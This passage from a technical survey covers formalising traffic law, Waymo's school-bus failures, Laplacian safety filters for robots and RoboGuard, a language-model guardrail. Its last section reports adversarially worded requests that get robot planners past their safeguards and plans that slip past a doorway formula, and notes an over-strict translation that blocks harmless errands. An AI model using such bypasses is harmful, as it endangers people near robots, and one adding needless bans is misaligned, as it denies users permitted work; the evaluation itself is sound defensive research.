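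- r1: *solid_line* ⇒ must not cross
- r2: *solid_line* and *lane_blocked* ⇒ may cross
- r3: *oncoming_traffic* ⇒ must not cross

with r2 stronger than r1, and r3 stronger than r2. If the program knows only that there is a solid line, it concludes that the car must not cross. When it learns that the lane is blocked, it withdraws that conclusion and permits crossing. If it then detects an oncoming car, it forbids crossing again. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion that already follows.

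With complete information, the two methods reach the same result. They differ when the sensor data don't show whether the lane is blocked. Under the temporal formula, the ban applies only once the program has established that the lane is not blocked, whereas in the defeasible version it applies until the program can prove the exception. The second default is safer and closer to how a court would treat a driver who claims an exception. The defeasible version is also easier to maintain, because a new exception in the law requires only one new rule and a priority.

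Deontic logic formalizes obligation and permission, the "must" and "may" of traffic law. If a car crosses the line, the formula "always not crossing" is false, but deontic logic can represent both the duty and the breach. It can also attach further duties to the breach, such as stopping after a collision. Manas and colleagues note that early work on traffic rules used deontic logic because it treats laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes be justified in violating.

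Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues combined the two logics in *Traffic Rules Encoding Using Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2020) and applied them to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Queensland drivers, who keep to the left, must not overtake a vehicle on its left. Exceptions include when the vehicle is signalling and turning right, or is stationary and can be passed safely. The logic handles the order of these clauses well, but it cannot determine what "safely" means. The group later added a step to find expressions that need interpretation before software can use them.

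Some exceptions also depend on who caused the situation. Ashton remarks that the law prohibits causing death but does not generally prohibit death itself. A typical safety constraint applies to a state regardless of how it came about, as with the distance formula that had no exception for cutting in. To express the legal rule, an engineer must model causes as well as positions. Crimes that depend on intent are even harder to express, and Ashton knew of no temporal logic that could represent intent.

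### Open texture and "reasonable care"

In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, examined the Dutch traffic code for features that had troubled earlier attempts to automate legal reasoning. He discussed exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague and open-textured terms, changes in the law, and the need for common sense. He then assessed three approaches to designing law-abiding vehicles and asked how far formal models of exceptions, arguments and precedents would help with each. A vehicle that has to work out the law while driving needs such models more than one whose engineers worked it out beforehand.

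Prakken's list separates problems that better logic can solve from those it can't. Defeasible rules and rulebooks help with exceptions and conflicts, but both assume that the meaning of the predicates is settled. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why that meaning is never complete. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons: the rule's writers could not foresee every combination of facts, and so they never decided what they wanted in the cases they had not foreseen.

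The predicate *lane_blocked* has the same problem. An unoccupied lorry with its hazard lights on blocks the lane, but a lorry at the back of a queue at a red light does not. A lorry whose driver has stopped to ask for directions could be classified either way. Engineers can add an exception for each such case they notice, but the next unforeseen case will remain undecided.

Some legal terms are vague on purpose. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave a judge to decide this after the event. (Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards of bodies such as ISO.) A limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to take "reasonable care" is a standard. The central provision of Dutch traffic law, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, is also a standard. It forbids behaviour that endangers or may endanger others on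 the road, or that obstructs or may obstruct traffic. The car behind the lorry might break it by waiting.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit situations that occur often. By that argument, large fleets of self-driving cars should have rules, since they meet the same situations thousands of times a week. But a company can't wait for legislators to write them, because it has to program the car before it sets off. Its engineers therefore turn the standard into a rule themselves, usually in private, and apply it to every car at once.

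A regulator can still apply the standard after the event. In January 2026, a self-driving car run by Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) opened an evaluation of whether the car had used appropriate caution. Investigators can consider any fact they find relevant, whereas the software could use only what its engineers had programmed it to measure.

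### Can something else stand in for judgement?

An engineer might argue that the software doesn't need to understand "reasonable" as long as it usually reaches the result a court would. Fixed thresholds, data on past cases, or a person who reviews doubtful situations might achieve that.

Thresholds are predictable, and if the company publishes them, anyone can criticise them. Courts sometimes provide them, as with the German decision on how much faster a truck must be to overtake. But the 60-second limit for the lorry would sometimes produce the wrong behaviour. The car would pull out across the solid line after a minute behind a lorry queuing at a 70-second red light, and it would wait a minute for no reason behind a lorry whose driver has set out traffic cones. Checking for traffic lights and cones would fix both errors, but each check adds another predicate with doubtful cases of its own.

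Court decisions establish what is lawful, but they provide data only on disputes that reached a court. Traffic recordings are far more plentiful, but they show what drivers do, which is not always lawful.

In January 2022, for example, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles with its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The software had a "rolling stop" function that could let a car go through an all-way stop "without first coming to a stop" (NHTSA, 2022). According to the recall report, as quoted by the trade site The EV Report, the car could do this at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and only if certain conditions were met. That is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, which looks like a round number that an engineer chose.

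Tesla's function allowed the car, within set thresholds, to roll through stop signs as many people do. In the German recordings of Maierhofer and colleagues, most drivers who broke the stop-sign rule rolled slowly over the line. A system that learned the meaning of "stop" from such recordings might well learn to roll. The legal duty to stop has no exception for a car that can see in every direction at an empty junction, though someone could argue that such a car doesn't need to stop and that the conditions made Tesla's function safe. NHTSA recorded the failure to stop as a safety risk. Tesla announced in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it would remove the function through a software update from early February 2022.

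### Waymo and the school buses

Tesla's engineers built the rolling stop deliberately, whereas Waymo's cars broke a clear rule that the company's software was supposed to follow. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must both stop and remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, Georgia, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past its other side. The car would have satisfied a formula that only required it to stop.

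Waymo recalled the software in December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives an unusually clear account of a conflict between two rules. The software was designed to make the car wait for school buses, but also to keep it from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path.

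The software already had features for priority vehicles, but the problem began when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After the change, it more often classified the car as impeding a bus. The wrong priority had probably been there before, but it did no visible harm while the two rules rarely conflicted. Testing either rule alone would not have revealed the error, nor would testing the old release. The fix changed the priority so that avoiding obstruction no longer outweighed staying stopped for a school bus.

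As Wongpiromsarn argues, an explicit rulebook would have made the priority easier to find, but it would not have shown that the prediction had changed. Better access to the law would not have helped either. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the law on school buses and uses a language model to conclude that the car should stop, but Waymo's cars had generally slowed or stopped already, and their mistake was starting again.

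Waymo's after-the-fact reviews led to a fix, but slowly. Its own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

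The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the autumn, five of them after Waymo had assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). The last cars received the fix only on 17 November, so those five don't prove that it failed. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would (Topka, 2025). As a specification, the request requires only a clock and a map, with no stop-arm detection or prediction, but Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

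### Asking a human

The violations continued after the update. The best-documented one also tests whether a person can decide doubtful cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

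This failure differed from the one in the recall. The only question was whether the predicate "signals active" was true, and the human assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not yet determined why. Human review depends on how well the reviewer can see the scene and how long they have to look at it, and here it overrode a car that had already stopped correctly. A more cautious design would keep the car still until the bus retracted its stop arms or drove away, whatever the assistant said, but the car would then sometimes block the road behind a broken-down bus.

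Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, so software that learned from the behaviour around it would have learned to pass too.

Even for this clear rule, NHTSA had to decide when it starts to apply. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) counts it as a violation to pass a school bus that has its arm out or shows signs of preparing to load or unload, for example by starting to extend the arm. It also asks Waymo for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus, so there may be exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through.

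In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established the causes, so it is not known how many incidents resemble the January case. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

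A June 2026 recall involves the same two weaknesses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who he said had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That may be true, but the totals can't show it without the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Even a lower violation rate would not excuse the violations by Waymo's cars, because the Texas rule requires each driver to remain stopped, however often other drivers fail to.

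## Passing people in corridors and keeping robot teams connected: Laplacian constraints

Waymo's engineers had a written rule about school buses, but the customs for passing people in a corridor are mostly unwritten. People leave more room for a stranger than for a wall, and in many places they pass on a usual side. A team of robots may also need a rule that no robot moves out of radio range of the others. Engineers can turn both the customs and the radio rule into constraints with a Laplacian, although the word has two meanings.

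On a continuous space, the Laplacian is the differential operator Δ, which adds up the second derivatives of a function. For a function h on a floor with coordinates x and y,

Δh = ∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y².

The Laplacian of a function h is negative where h is higher than the average of the values around it. On a graph, a set of nodes with links between them, the Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A. The matrix A lists the weight of the link between each pair of nodes, with zero for no link, and D is the diagonal matrix of the total weight of each node's links. Multiplying L by a vector of node values gives, for each node, the weighted sum of the differences between its value and its neighbours' values.

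If we divide the floor into square cells of side s and link each cell to its four neighbours with weight 1, the usual approximation of Δh at a cell is the sum of the four neighbouring values minus 4h, divided by s². The graph Laplacian L gives 4h minus the same sum. The grid approximation of Δ is therefore −L/s², so a computer that solves an equation in Δ cell by cell is using a graph Laplacian. The nodes are patches of floor in the corridor problem and robots in the team problem.

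### A safety function from a map

For the cart on its track, h was the distance to a line. A real corridor has walls, chairs and people, and the robot needs one h that covers them all. If h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, its slope jumps from 1 to −1 in the middle of the corridor, where the nearest obstacle switches from one wall to the other. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, found in simulation that a filter based on distance made the robot oscillate where the slope jumped.

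Their alternative starts from an occupancy map, a grid on which the robot's sensors mark each cell as free or occupied. The robot's computer then solves Poisson's equation

Δh = f in the free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where the engineer chooses f, the forcing function, to be negative everywhere. The solution resembles a rubber sheet that the obstacles hold down at height zero while air pressure pushes it up from below.

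This h is positive everywhere in the free space. At a lowest point inside the space, h would curve upwards or stay flat in every direction, so Δh could not be negative there. The lowest points must therefore lie on the obstacle surfaces, where h is zero. Hopf's lemma shows that h also has a nonzero slope at those surfaces, so the filter always has a direction that leads away from the obstacle.

For a straight corridor 2 metres wide, let x be the distance from the left wall and choose f = −1. Nothing changes along the corridor, so the equation becomes h″ = −1, with h = 0 at x = 0 and at x = 2. The solution is

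h = x(2 − x)/2.

Its slope is 1 − x, which passes smoothly through zero in the middle. At 0.2 metres from the wall, h is 0.18 and the slope is 0.8. If the robot moves towards the wall at speed u, h falls at a rate of 0.8u. With γ = 1 per second, the CBF condition allows h to fall by at most 0.18 per second, so u can be at most 0.225 metres per second.

Using the plain distance as h would have given a speed limit of 0.2, so the two methods hardly differ near a wall. The constant in f doesn't affect the speed limit, because doubling it doubles both h and its slope.

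A cluttered room has no such formula, so the computer finds the values numerically on the grid. With f = −1, each cell's value has to equal the average of its four neighbours, plus s²/4. The computer starts from a guess and corrects the cells repeatedly until their values stop changing. In the corridor, the two neighbours along its length have the same value as the cell itself, so the rule reduces to the average of the other two, plus s²/2. With cells of 0.2 metres, the value at x = 0.2 is the average of 0 and 0.32, plus 0.02, which is 0.18 again.

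Bahati and colleagues prove that the free space is forward invariant for a robot that reaches its commanded velocity instantly. For a robot that changes velocity gradually, they subtract from h a term that grows with the gap between its actual velocity and a safe one, similar to the braking-distance term for the loaded cart. They ran the method on a four-legged robot and a humanoid among moving obstacles.

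### More caution around people

This h treats a person and a filing cabinet of the same shape alike. The same Caltech group, with a co-author from Tufts University, addresses this in a second paper. Bahati, Bena and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields*, keep h to mark the safe set but replace its slope in the CBF condition with a separate vector field v, the guidance field:

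v·u ≥ −γh.

At each obstacle surface, v points directly away from the obstacle, and the engineer chooses its length b. (The papers write b with a minus sign because they measure it in the direction into the obstacle.) Between the surfaces, each component of v satisfies Laplace's equation, which is Poisson's equation with zero on the right-hand side. On the grid, the value in each cell is the average of the values in neighbouring cells, so v changes smoothly from one obstacle to the next.

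The robot avoids collisions whatever the size of b. At an obstacle's surface, h is zero, so the condition requires v·u ≥ 0, and since v points away from the obstacle, the robot cannot move into it. The size of b affects only how early and how strongly the filter corrects the robot's motion. An engineer can therefore adjust b to change how the robot behaves around people without redoing the proof.

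If a person replaces the left wall, with b = 1.7, and the right wall has b = 0.5, Laplace's equation in one dimension makes v a straight line, v = 1.7 − 1.1x. At 0.2 metres from the person, v is 1.48, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.18/1.48, or about 0.12 metres per second. At 0.2 metres from the wall, v has a length of 0.28 and the limit is about 0.64 metres per second. The table gives the speed limits in metres per second at three distances. The second column, with b = 1 on both sides, matches the ordinary Poisson filter because v is then the slope of h.

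| Distance | b = 1 on both sides | Towards the person (1.7) | Towards the wall (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 m | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 m | 0.53 | 0.25 | 5.33 |

The robot slows down much earlier for the person, but it doesn't have to keep a minimum distance. If an operator steers it straight at the person and it always moves as fast as the filter allows, the gap shrinks from 50 centimetres to 10 in about 2.6 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds when b is 1 on both sides. To enforce a fixed gap of half a metre, the engineer would have to enlarge the person's outline on the map by half a metre before solving for h.

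The choice of f, which cancelled out before, now matters. Doubling f doubles h but leaves v unchanged, so every speed limit in the last two columns doubles. How cautiously the robot treats a person depends on b, γ and f together, so an outsider who knows only b can predict little about how close the robot will come and how fast.

Bahati and colleagues leave the choice of b to the user. In one simulated indoor scene, they give a wall priority 1, a chair 3 and a person 6. The formula 1 − e^(−αr) converts each priority r into a risk between 0 and 1, which determines where b lies between a minimum and a maximum. The custom of giving people room does not determine α, but α affects how the person's risk compares with the wall's. The person's risk is 2.4 times the wall's if α is 0.5, and 4.7 times if α is 0.1.

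The method can also base b on how uncertain the map is or how fast an obstacle moves. In the speed version, the risk is the obstacle's speed divided by the sum of that speed and a reference speed. With a reference of 1 metre per second, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second has a risk of 0.62, but someone standing still has a risk of zero, the same as a wall. An engineer would have to combine speed with the object's class for the robot to behave sensibly around a person waiting for a lift.

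### Which side to pass on

The guidance field can express a preference for one side, such as "always go round people anticlockwise", because it does not have to be the slope of a function. This rule needs a field that points forwards all the way round a closed loop. A slope cannot do that, because anyone who walks a closed loop around a hill ends at the height where they started, so every climb has a matching descent.

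Yang and colleagues use this in Safe-SAGE, their system for walking robots. They draw a second curve around the obstacles, a small distance from the surface, and make v point along it. The direction of v sets the passing side, and its length, c, sets the strength of the preference. At the surface itself, v still points straight away from the obstacle, so the argument that the robot avoids collisions still holds.

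With invented values of c = 1, γ = 1 and h = 0.3 on the curve, the condition lets the robot travel in the disfavoured direction at up to 0.3 metres per second, so it may still pass on the wrong side, only more slowly. On the curve, v also has no component towards or away from the person, so the condition doesn't limit how fast the robot moves straight at them. The condition limits this motion again as the robot gets closer and v turns outwards. An engineer who sets a very strong side preference should therefore check the approach speed just inside the curve.

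### Safe-SAGE on a walking robot

The main test robot was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. It uses two lidars (laser distance sensors) and a depth camera on a gimbal to build a 5 by 5 metre occupancy map with 5-centimetre cells. A small neural network finds people in the camera image. When a person leaves the camera's view, a tracker follows them by lidar so that the robot continues to treat them as a person rather than an object.

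The robot is longer than it is wide, so whether it fits in a space depends on its heading. The onboard computer solves for h at ten headings, about 15 times a second. Between updates, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 11 centimetres. To allow for this, the program estimates how fast h is changing at each point and assumes people keep their current velocity. A planner that looks several steps ahead runs 100 times a second, and a final filter corrects the command every time the robot updates its estimate of its own position.

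To measure how much extra room the robot leaves for people, Yang and colleagues had a person walk towards it in a U-shaped corridor and then stop, trapping the robot in a closed space. With b = 1.7 for people and 0.5 for objects, the robot settled on average 0.318 metres from the centre of the free space, on the side away from the person. With b = 1 for both and no preferred side, it settled 0.008 metres from the centre, on the side nearer the person. The first shift is in the same direction as in the corridor example, where v changes sign 55 centimetres beyond the middle.

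With the modified field, the robot could start up to 0.75 metres towards the wrong side of a person and still pass on the preferred side. With the plain field, it had to start at least 0.1 metres towards the preferred side.

Both results show that the numbers in the controller change the robot's path as intended. Yang and colleagues report no ratings from the people in the corridor, so the results don't show whether those people felt better treated. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs. Further trials in a cafeteria, outdoors and on a humanoid were demonstrations without comparable measurements.

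The safety theorem holds for each fixed heading. If the robot turns beside someone, its rear can swing into space that was free a moment before, and the proof does not cover this. Yang and colleagues suggest two corrections to the constraint that would extend the guarantee to turning, and they report that safety held in all the hardware trials. The theorem also assumes that the map is correct and that the robot reaches each commanded velocity instantly, which a walking robot cannot do.

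If the map still contains a person's outline but the tracker has lost the "human" label, the robot avoids a collision but treats the person as an object. In the corridor example, its speed limit 20 centimetres from the person would rise from 0.12 to 0.45 metres per second. The theorem would still hold, even though the robot would no longer be doing what the system was built for.

### From "respect" to a number

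Safe-SAGE encodes respect for a person by setting b to 1.7, compared with 0.5 for an object, and by specifying a direction of travel around the person. Yang and colleagues tuned these values by hand and leave a principled method, or one that learns from data, to future work. The value for a person is 3.4 times the value for an object, whereas the indoor example in the previous paper ranked a person six times as high as a wall. Neither paper derives its ratio from observations of how people pass one another.

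People also adjust to the person they meet. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) describes the task as translating "fluid social negotiations into rigid algorithmic decisions". Its example questions include whether the approaching person is elderly or disabled and whether the robot's cargo is urgent. In principle, an engineer could add a class with a higher b for someone using a white cane. But the robot would have to recognise the cane reliably, and someone with poor balance but no visible aid would not benefit.

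A slower robot is not always more polite, either. *Pedestrian – Robot Collaboration in Urban Unstructured Environment* (2025), a field test on urban paths, found that slow robots cause congestion while fast ones put people under more stress. Raising b for everyone would slow the robot, reducing stress but causing congestion.

Pavement robots may eventually be given an official minimum distance to keep from people. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an introductory report to a planned series numbered ISO 4448, defines a "shy distance" as the minimum that a robot in a public space "must attempt to maintain from bystanders". The definition gives no value in metres. An authority sets the base value, and other rules can use multiples of it. For example, a robot might keep half a shy distance when passing another robot, but three when following a person. If a city chose 0.6 metres, these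 distances would be 0.3 and 1.8 metres.

Wray (2021), in *New standards on the way for delivery robots*, reported an earlier proposed principle that robots should "respect the shy distance normally observed by humans walking or standing". That wording would have required someone to measure what people do, which varies with the place and the crowd. Under the 2024 definition, an authority sets the distance instead. That distance is no longer tied to local habit, but the operator knows what it is, and a resident can check with a tape measure whether a robot kept to it, which nobody on the pavement could do for a value of b.

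The shy distance is easy to write as a constraint, with h equal to the distance to the nearest bystander minus the shy distance, but it can be impossible to satisfy. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot and a person who are each half a metre wide can have at most 1 metre between them. If two people walk side by side and take up 1.2 metres, the robot can leave at most 30 centimetres. A strict filter with a shy distance of 0.6 metres would make the robot back away from them as far as it could, while the guidance field would let it creep past. The word "attempt" in ISO's definition allows either behaviour, so the filter's designer has to choose between them.

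Moe and Andrews, in *Make Room for Robots* (2026), mention another answer in the draft standards, a rule that robots should stand aside. They also describe a problem that no minimum distance can detect. Pedestrians in Chicago reported jumping out of the way of a delivery robot that came towards them with its headlights on. When a pedestrian steps aside, the distance grows and h rises, just as it does when the robot gives way, so a log of h would show the robot complying throughout. A rule that the robot must yield has to identify who moved first, which requires a record of events over time as well as the distance.

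By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the Chicago programme, and over a quarter of them had also submitted incident reports. The incidents included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs.

Most of the ISO 4448 series is still unfinished. ISO received the proposals for part 5, on which human pathways robots may use, and part 7, on how they should behave there, on the same day in May 2024. Part 5 was still at the proposal stage in July 2026. ISO lists part 3, on planning journeys, as a working-group draft. The standards will have no direct legal force in the United States, but Moe and Andrews point out that cities could refer to them in permits for delivery robots. Some cities already have their own rules. Los Angeles, for example, regulates the speed and weight of such robots.

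### Keeping a team in contact

Suppose three robots inspect a basement where thick walls block radio signals, so the first can reach the third only through the second. The rule is that the team must not split. Give each pair of robots a link whose weight runs from 0, for no contact, to 1, for a strong signal, and form the matrix L = D − A. For robots in a line with link weights w₁ and w₂, it is

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
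|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | w₁ | −w₁ | 0 |
| Robot 2 | −w₁ | w₁ + w₂ | −w₂ |
| Robot 3 | 0 | −w₂ | w₂ |

The team is connected exactly when λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, is positive. If each robot i has some value x_i, then xᵀLx equals the sum over all links of the link's weight times (x_i − x_j)². This sum is zero when every robot has the same value, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the team has split into two groups, the sum is also zero when one group has the value 1 and the other −1, so λ₂ is zero as well. If the team is connected, values that are not all equal must differ across some link, which makes the sum positive, and so λ₂ is positive. The mathematician Miroslav Fiedler named λ₂ the algebraic connectivity of a graph in 1973.

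For the three robots in a line,

λ₂ = w₁ + w₂ − √(w₁² + w₂² − w₁w₂).

With both weights at 1, λ₂ = 2 − 1 = 1. If the third robot drifts behind a wall and the weight of its link drops to 0.1, λ₂ is 1.1 − 0.954, or about 0.15. If that weight falls to zero, the team has split and λ₂ is zero.

To turn this into a barrier function, the engineer models each link's weight as a smooth function of the distance between its two robots, chooses a minimum ε for λ₂, and sets h = λ₂ − ε. The rate of change of λ₂ is Σ (dw_ij/dt)(v_i − v_j)², summed over all links, where w_ij is the weight of the link between robots i and j, and v is now the unit eigenvector for λ₂. The CBF condition requires this rate to be at least −γ(λ₂ − ε).

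In the example with weights 1 and 0.1, the factor (v_i − v_j)² is 1.42 for the weak link and 0.004 for the strong one, so the constraint acts almost entirely on the link that is about to break. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 1 per second, the weak link's weight may fall by at most about 0.03 per second, while the first two robots may move apart much more freely. A simpler rule that keeps every existing link above some strength would also keep the team together, but it would stop the third robot from giving up its link to the second even if it had a good link to the first. The λ₂ constraint allows the third robot to do this.

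Calculating λ₂ requires information about the whole team, which the robots have to exchange over the same links they are trying to protect. When λ₂ and the third eigenvalue are equal, as they are for three robots with equal links between every pair, λ₂ has no single rate of change and the condition needs a more careful form. The weights are only a model. If someone closes a steel door between two robots, the signal disappears although neither robot has moved, and the robots could not have prevented this by choosing different speeds.

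Connectivity can also conflict with courtesy. If the third robot stops to let someone pass in a corridor while the other two drive on, its link to them weakens, so either they have to wait or it has to hurry past the person. When the two constraints cannot both hold, the team needs a ranking of them, like the ones in rulebooks.

### Which rules fit on a graph

Engineers impose the λ₂ constraint for their own purposes. Neither ISO 10218 nor the Machinery Regulation sets a minimum λ₂. The communication rule in the Siemens humanoid cell covered a single link and required the robot to halt when that link timed out. A duty to keep a command link between a drone and its pilot, and to land the drone if the link fails, would have the same form. For two nodes, λ₂ is twice the weight of the link, so a minimum λ₂ adds nothing to a minimum signal strength. Temporal logic is better suited to expressing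 the duty to land, because that duty describes what must happen after a failure.

A regulator could write a rule for fleets that does need the whole graph, for instance that the remaining robots must stay connected if any one of them fails. If links are either present or absent, Fiedler's work shows that λ₂ > 1 is enough. Four robots in a ring have a λ₂ of 2 and stay connected if any one fails, whereas a line of three or more robots has a λ₂ of at most 1 and splits if one in the middle fails. However, requiring λ₂ > 1 is stricter than the rule. Ten robots in a ring also survive any single failure, but their λ₂ is only 0.38, so the constraint would force them closer together even though they already satisfy the rule.

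A connected graph also doesn't guarantee that anyone at the other end can help. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and so many Waymo cars asked remote staff for confirmation that the staff could not keep up. Moe and Andrews report nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. In a star graph of such a fleet, with every car linked to the operations centre at weight 1, λ₂ is 1 whether there are ten cars or a thousand, so it doesn't measure how many cars are waiting for help. Moe and Andrews suggest minimum staffing ratios, which would limit how many cars each assistant has to serve.

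A graph can also represent relations between people. Most people avoid walking between two others who are talking. If the robot's software links the two speakers and draws the link on the map as an obstacle, the Poisson method will keep the robot from passing between them. But if the speakers stand on opposite sides of a narrow corridor, the link blocks it completely, and the robot would wait until the conversation ended, even though a nurse in a hurry would say "excuse me" and walk through. Adding labels such as "patient" or "fire door" to the nodes turns the graph into a scene graph, which a language model can read.

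## Site and household safety rules translated by language models

The rule "do not block exits" applies in every building, but a robot can't follow it until someone has worked out where the exits are. Engineers can translate a traffic code once for a whole country, but they need to translate a site rule again for each building and whenever somebody moves the furniture. Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which can use a scene graph to write constraints for a particular place. The aim is semantic safety, which depends on what objects and situations mean as well as on distances and forces.

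### From "do not block exits" to a formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots whose plans come from a language model. The operator first gives RoboGuard a list of rules in plain English and a description of the robot's commands. On the test robot, *goto* drives the robot to a place, *map_region* does the same and looks for new objects there, *inspect* drives up to an object and examines it, and *answer* sends the user a reply.

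While the robot works, its software builds a map of places and objects, with links that show which places connect and which places the robot can reach each object from. A second language model receives this map as text, along with the rules. It does not receive the user's request, so clever wording there can't cause it to drop a rule. For each rule, the model writes a short reason and a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). The formula's predicates are the robot's commands applied to this map.

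With a doorway on the map, the translation looks like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not block exits |
| Relevant part of the map | *doorway_1*, a place the robot can drive to |
| Model's reason | The robot should not block the doorway, so if it goes there, it must leave immediately |
| Formula | always (*goto(doorway_1)* → eventually not *goto(doorway_1)*) |

Ravichandran and colleagues list this rule as an example, but in their published run, the model derived the same formula from "do not harm anyone". An ordinary program then joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into a finite automaton, like those that monitor traffic rules. The automaton reads the proposed plan one command at a time, and the plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

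In this last stage, the published algorithm either passes the whole plan or returns only the safety formula, although the paper describes the stage as keeping as much of the user's request as safety allows. A robot can satisfy the formula in the table by standing still, so if one of five errands breaks a rule, it may do none of them unless the planner proposes something else.

### What the doorway formula lets through

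The formula stops the most obvious violation, a plan to drive to the doorway and stay there. Other plans get past it:

| Planned commands | Result | Robot's final position |
|---|---|---|
| *goto(doorway_1)* | rejected | in the doorway |
| *goto(doorway_1)*, then *goto(hall_1)* | accepted | in the hall |
| *goto(doorway_1)*, then *answer("I have arrived")* | accepted | in the doorway |
| *map_region(doorway_1)* | accepted | in the doorway |

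The predicate *goto(doorway_1)* is true while the robot carries out that command, not while it is in the doorway. In the third plan, the predicate becomes false when the robot sends its reply, although the robot hasn't moved. In the fourth, the robot reaches the doorway through a different command, so the predicate is never true.

The word "immediately" in the model's reason has also become "eventually" in the formula, which sets no deadline. A closer translation, which needs a time limit and a predicate for the robot's position, would be *always (in_doorway_1 → eventually within 10 seconds not in_doorway_1)*.

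The "eventually" in this formula comes from a template for rules about blocking, which Ravichandran and colleagues wrote into the language model's standing instructions. The model identified *doorway_1* as an exit and filled in its name. This step is useful because it requires knowledge of the building, but a mistake in the template recurs at every doorway.

### How many unsafe plans RoboGuard stopped

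The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a hazardous area and driving into a person. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried them on three types of simulated map, which gave 210 trials for each way of asking. The rules required the robot to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.

| Type of request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
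|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Harmful, worded to get around the planner's own safeguards | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary tasks | 100% | 100% |

The figure of 0.1 percent can't come from 210 trials, because one failure in 210 is almost 0.5 percent, but the drop in the second row is large either way. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's map and formulas, 5.2 percent of the harmful requests succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 adversarially worded requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it. Zero failures in 35 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

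The perfect score on ordinary tasks, such as finding a place to sit or counting the chairs, is weaker evidence. Each type of environment had ten of these tasks. In one published example, the model translated "do not harm anyone" into formulas that banned the robot from driving to any place where a person was and from inspecting a knife, a hammer or a drill. The robot therefore could not bring someone a drink or check whether the drill was charged, but none of the ten tasks required anything similar.

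In another test, the team replaced the rules on harm and privacy with "do not obstruct first responders" and "avoid hazardous areas", and the robot did complete tasks such as triaging people after a disaster. The operator's choice of rules can therefore matter as much as their translation.

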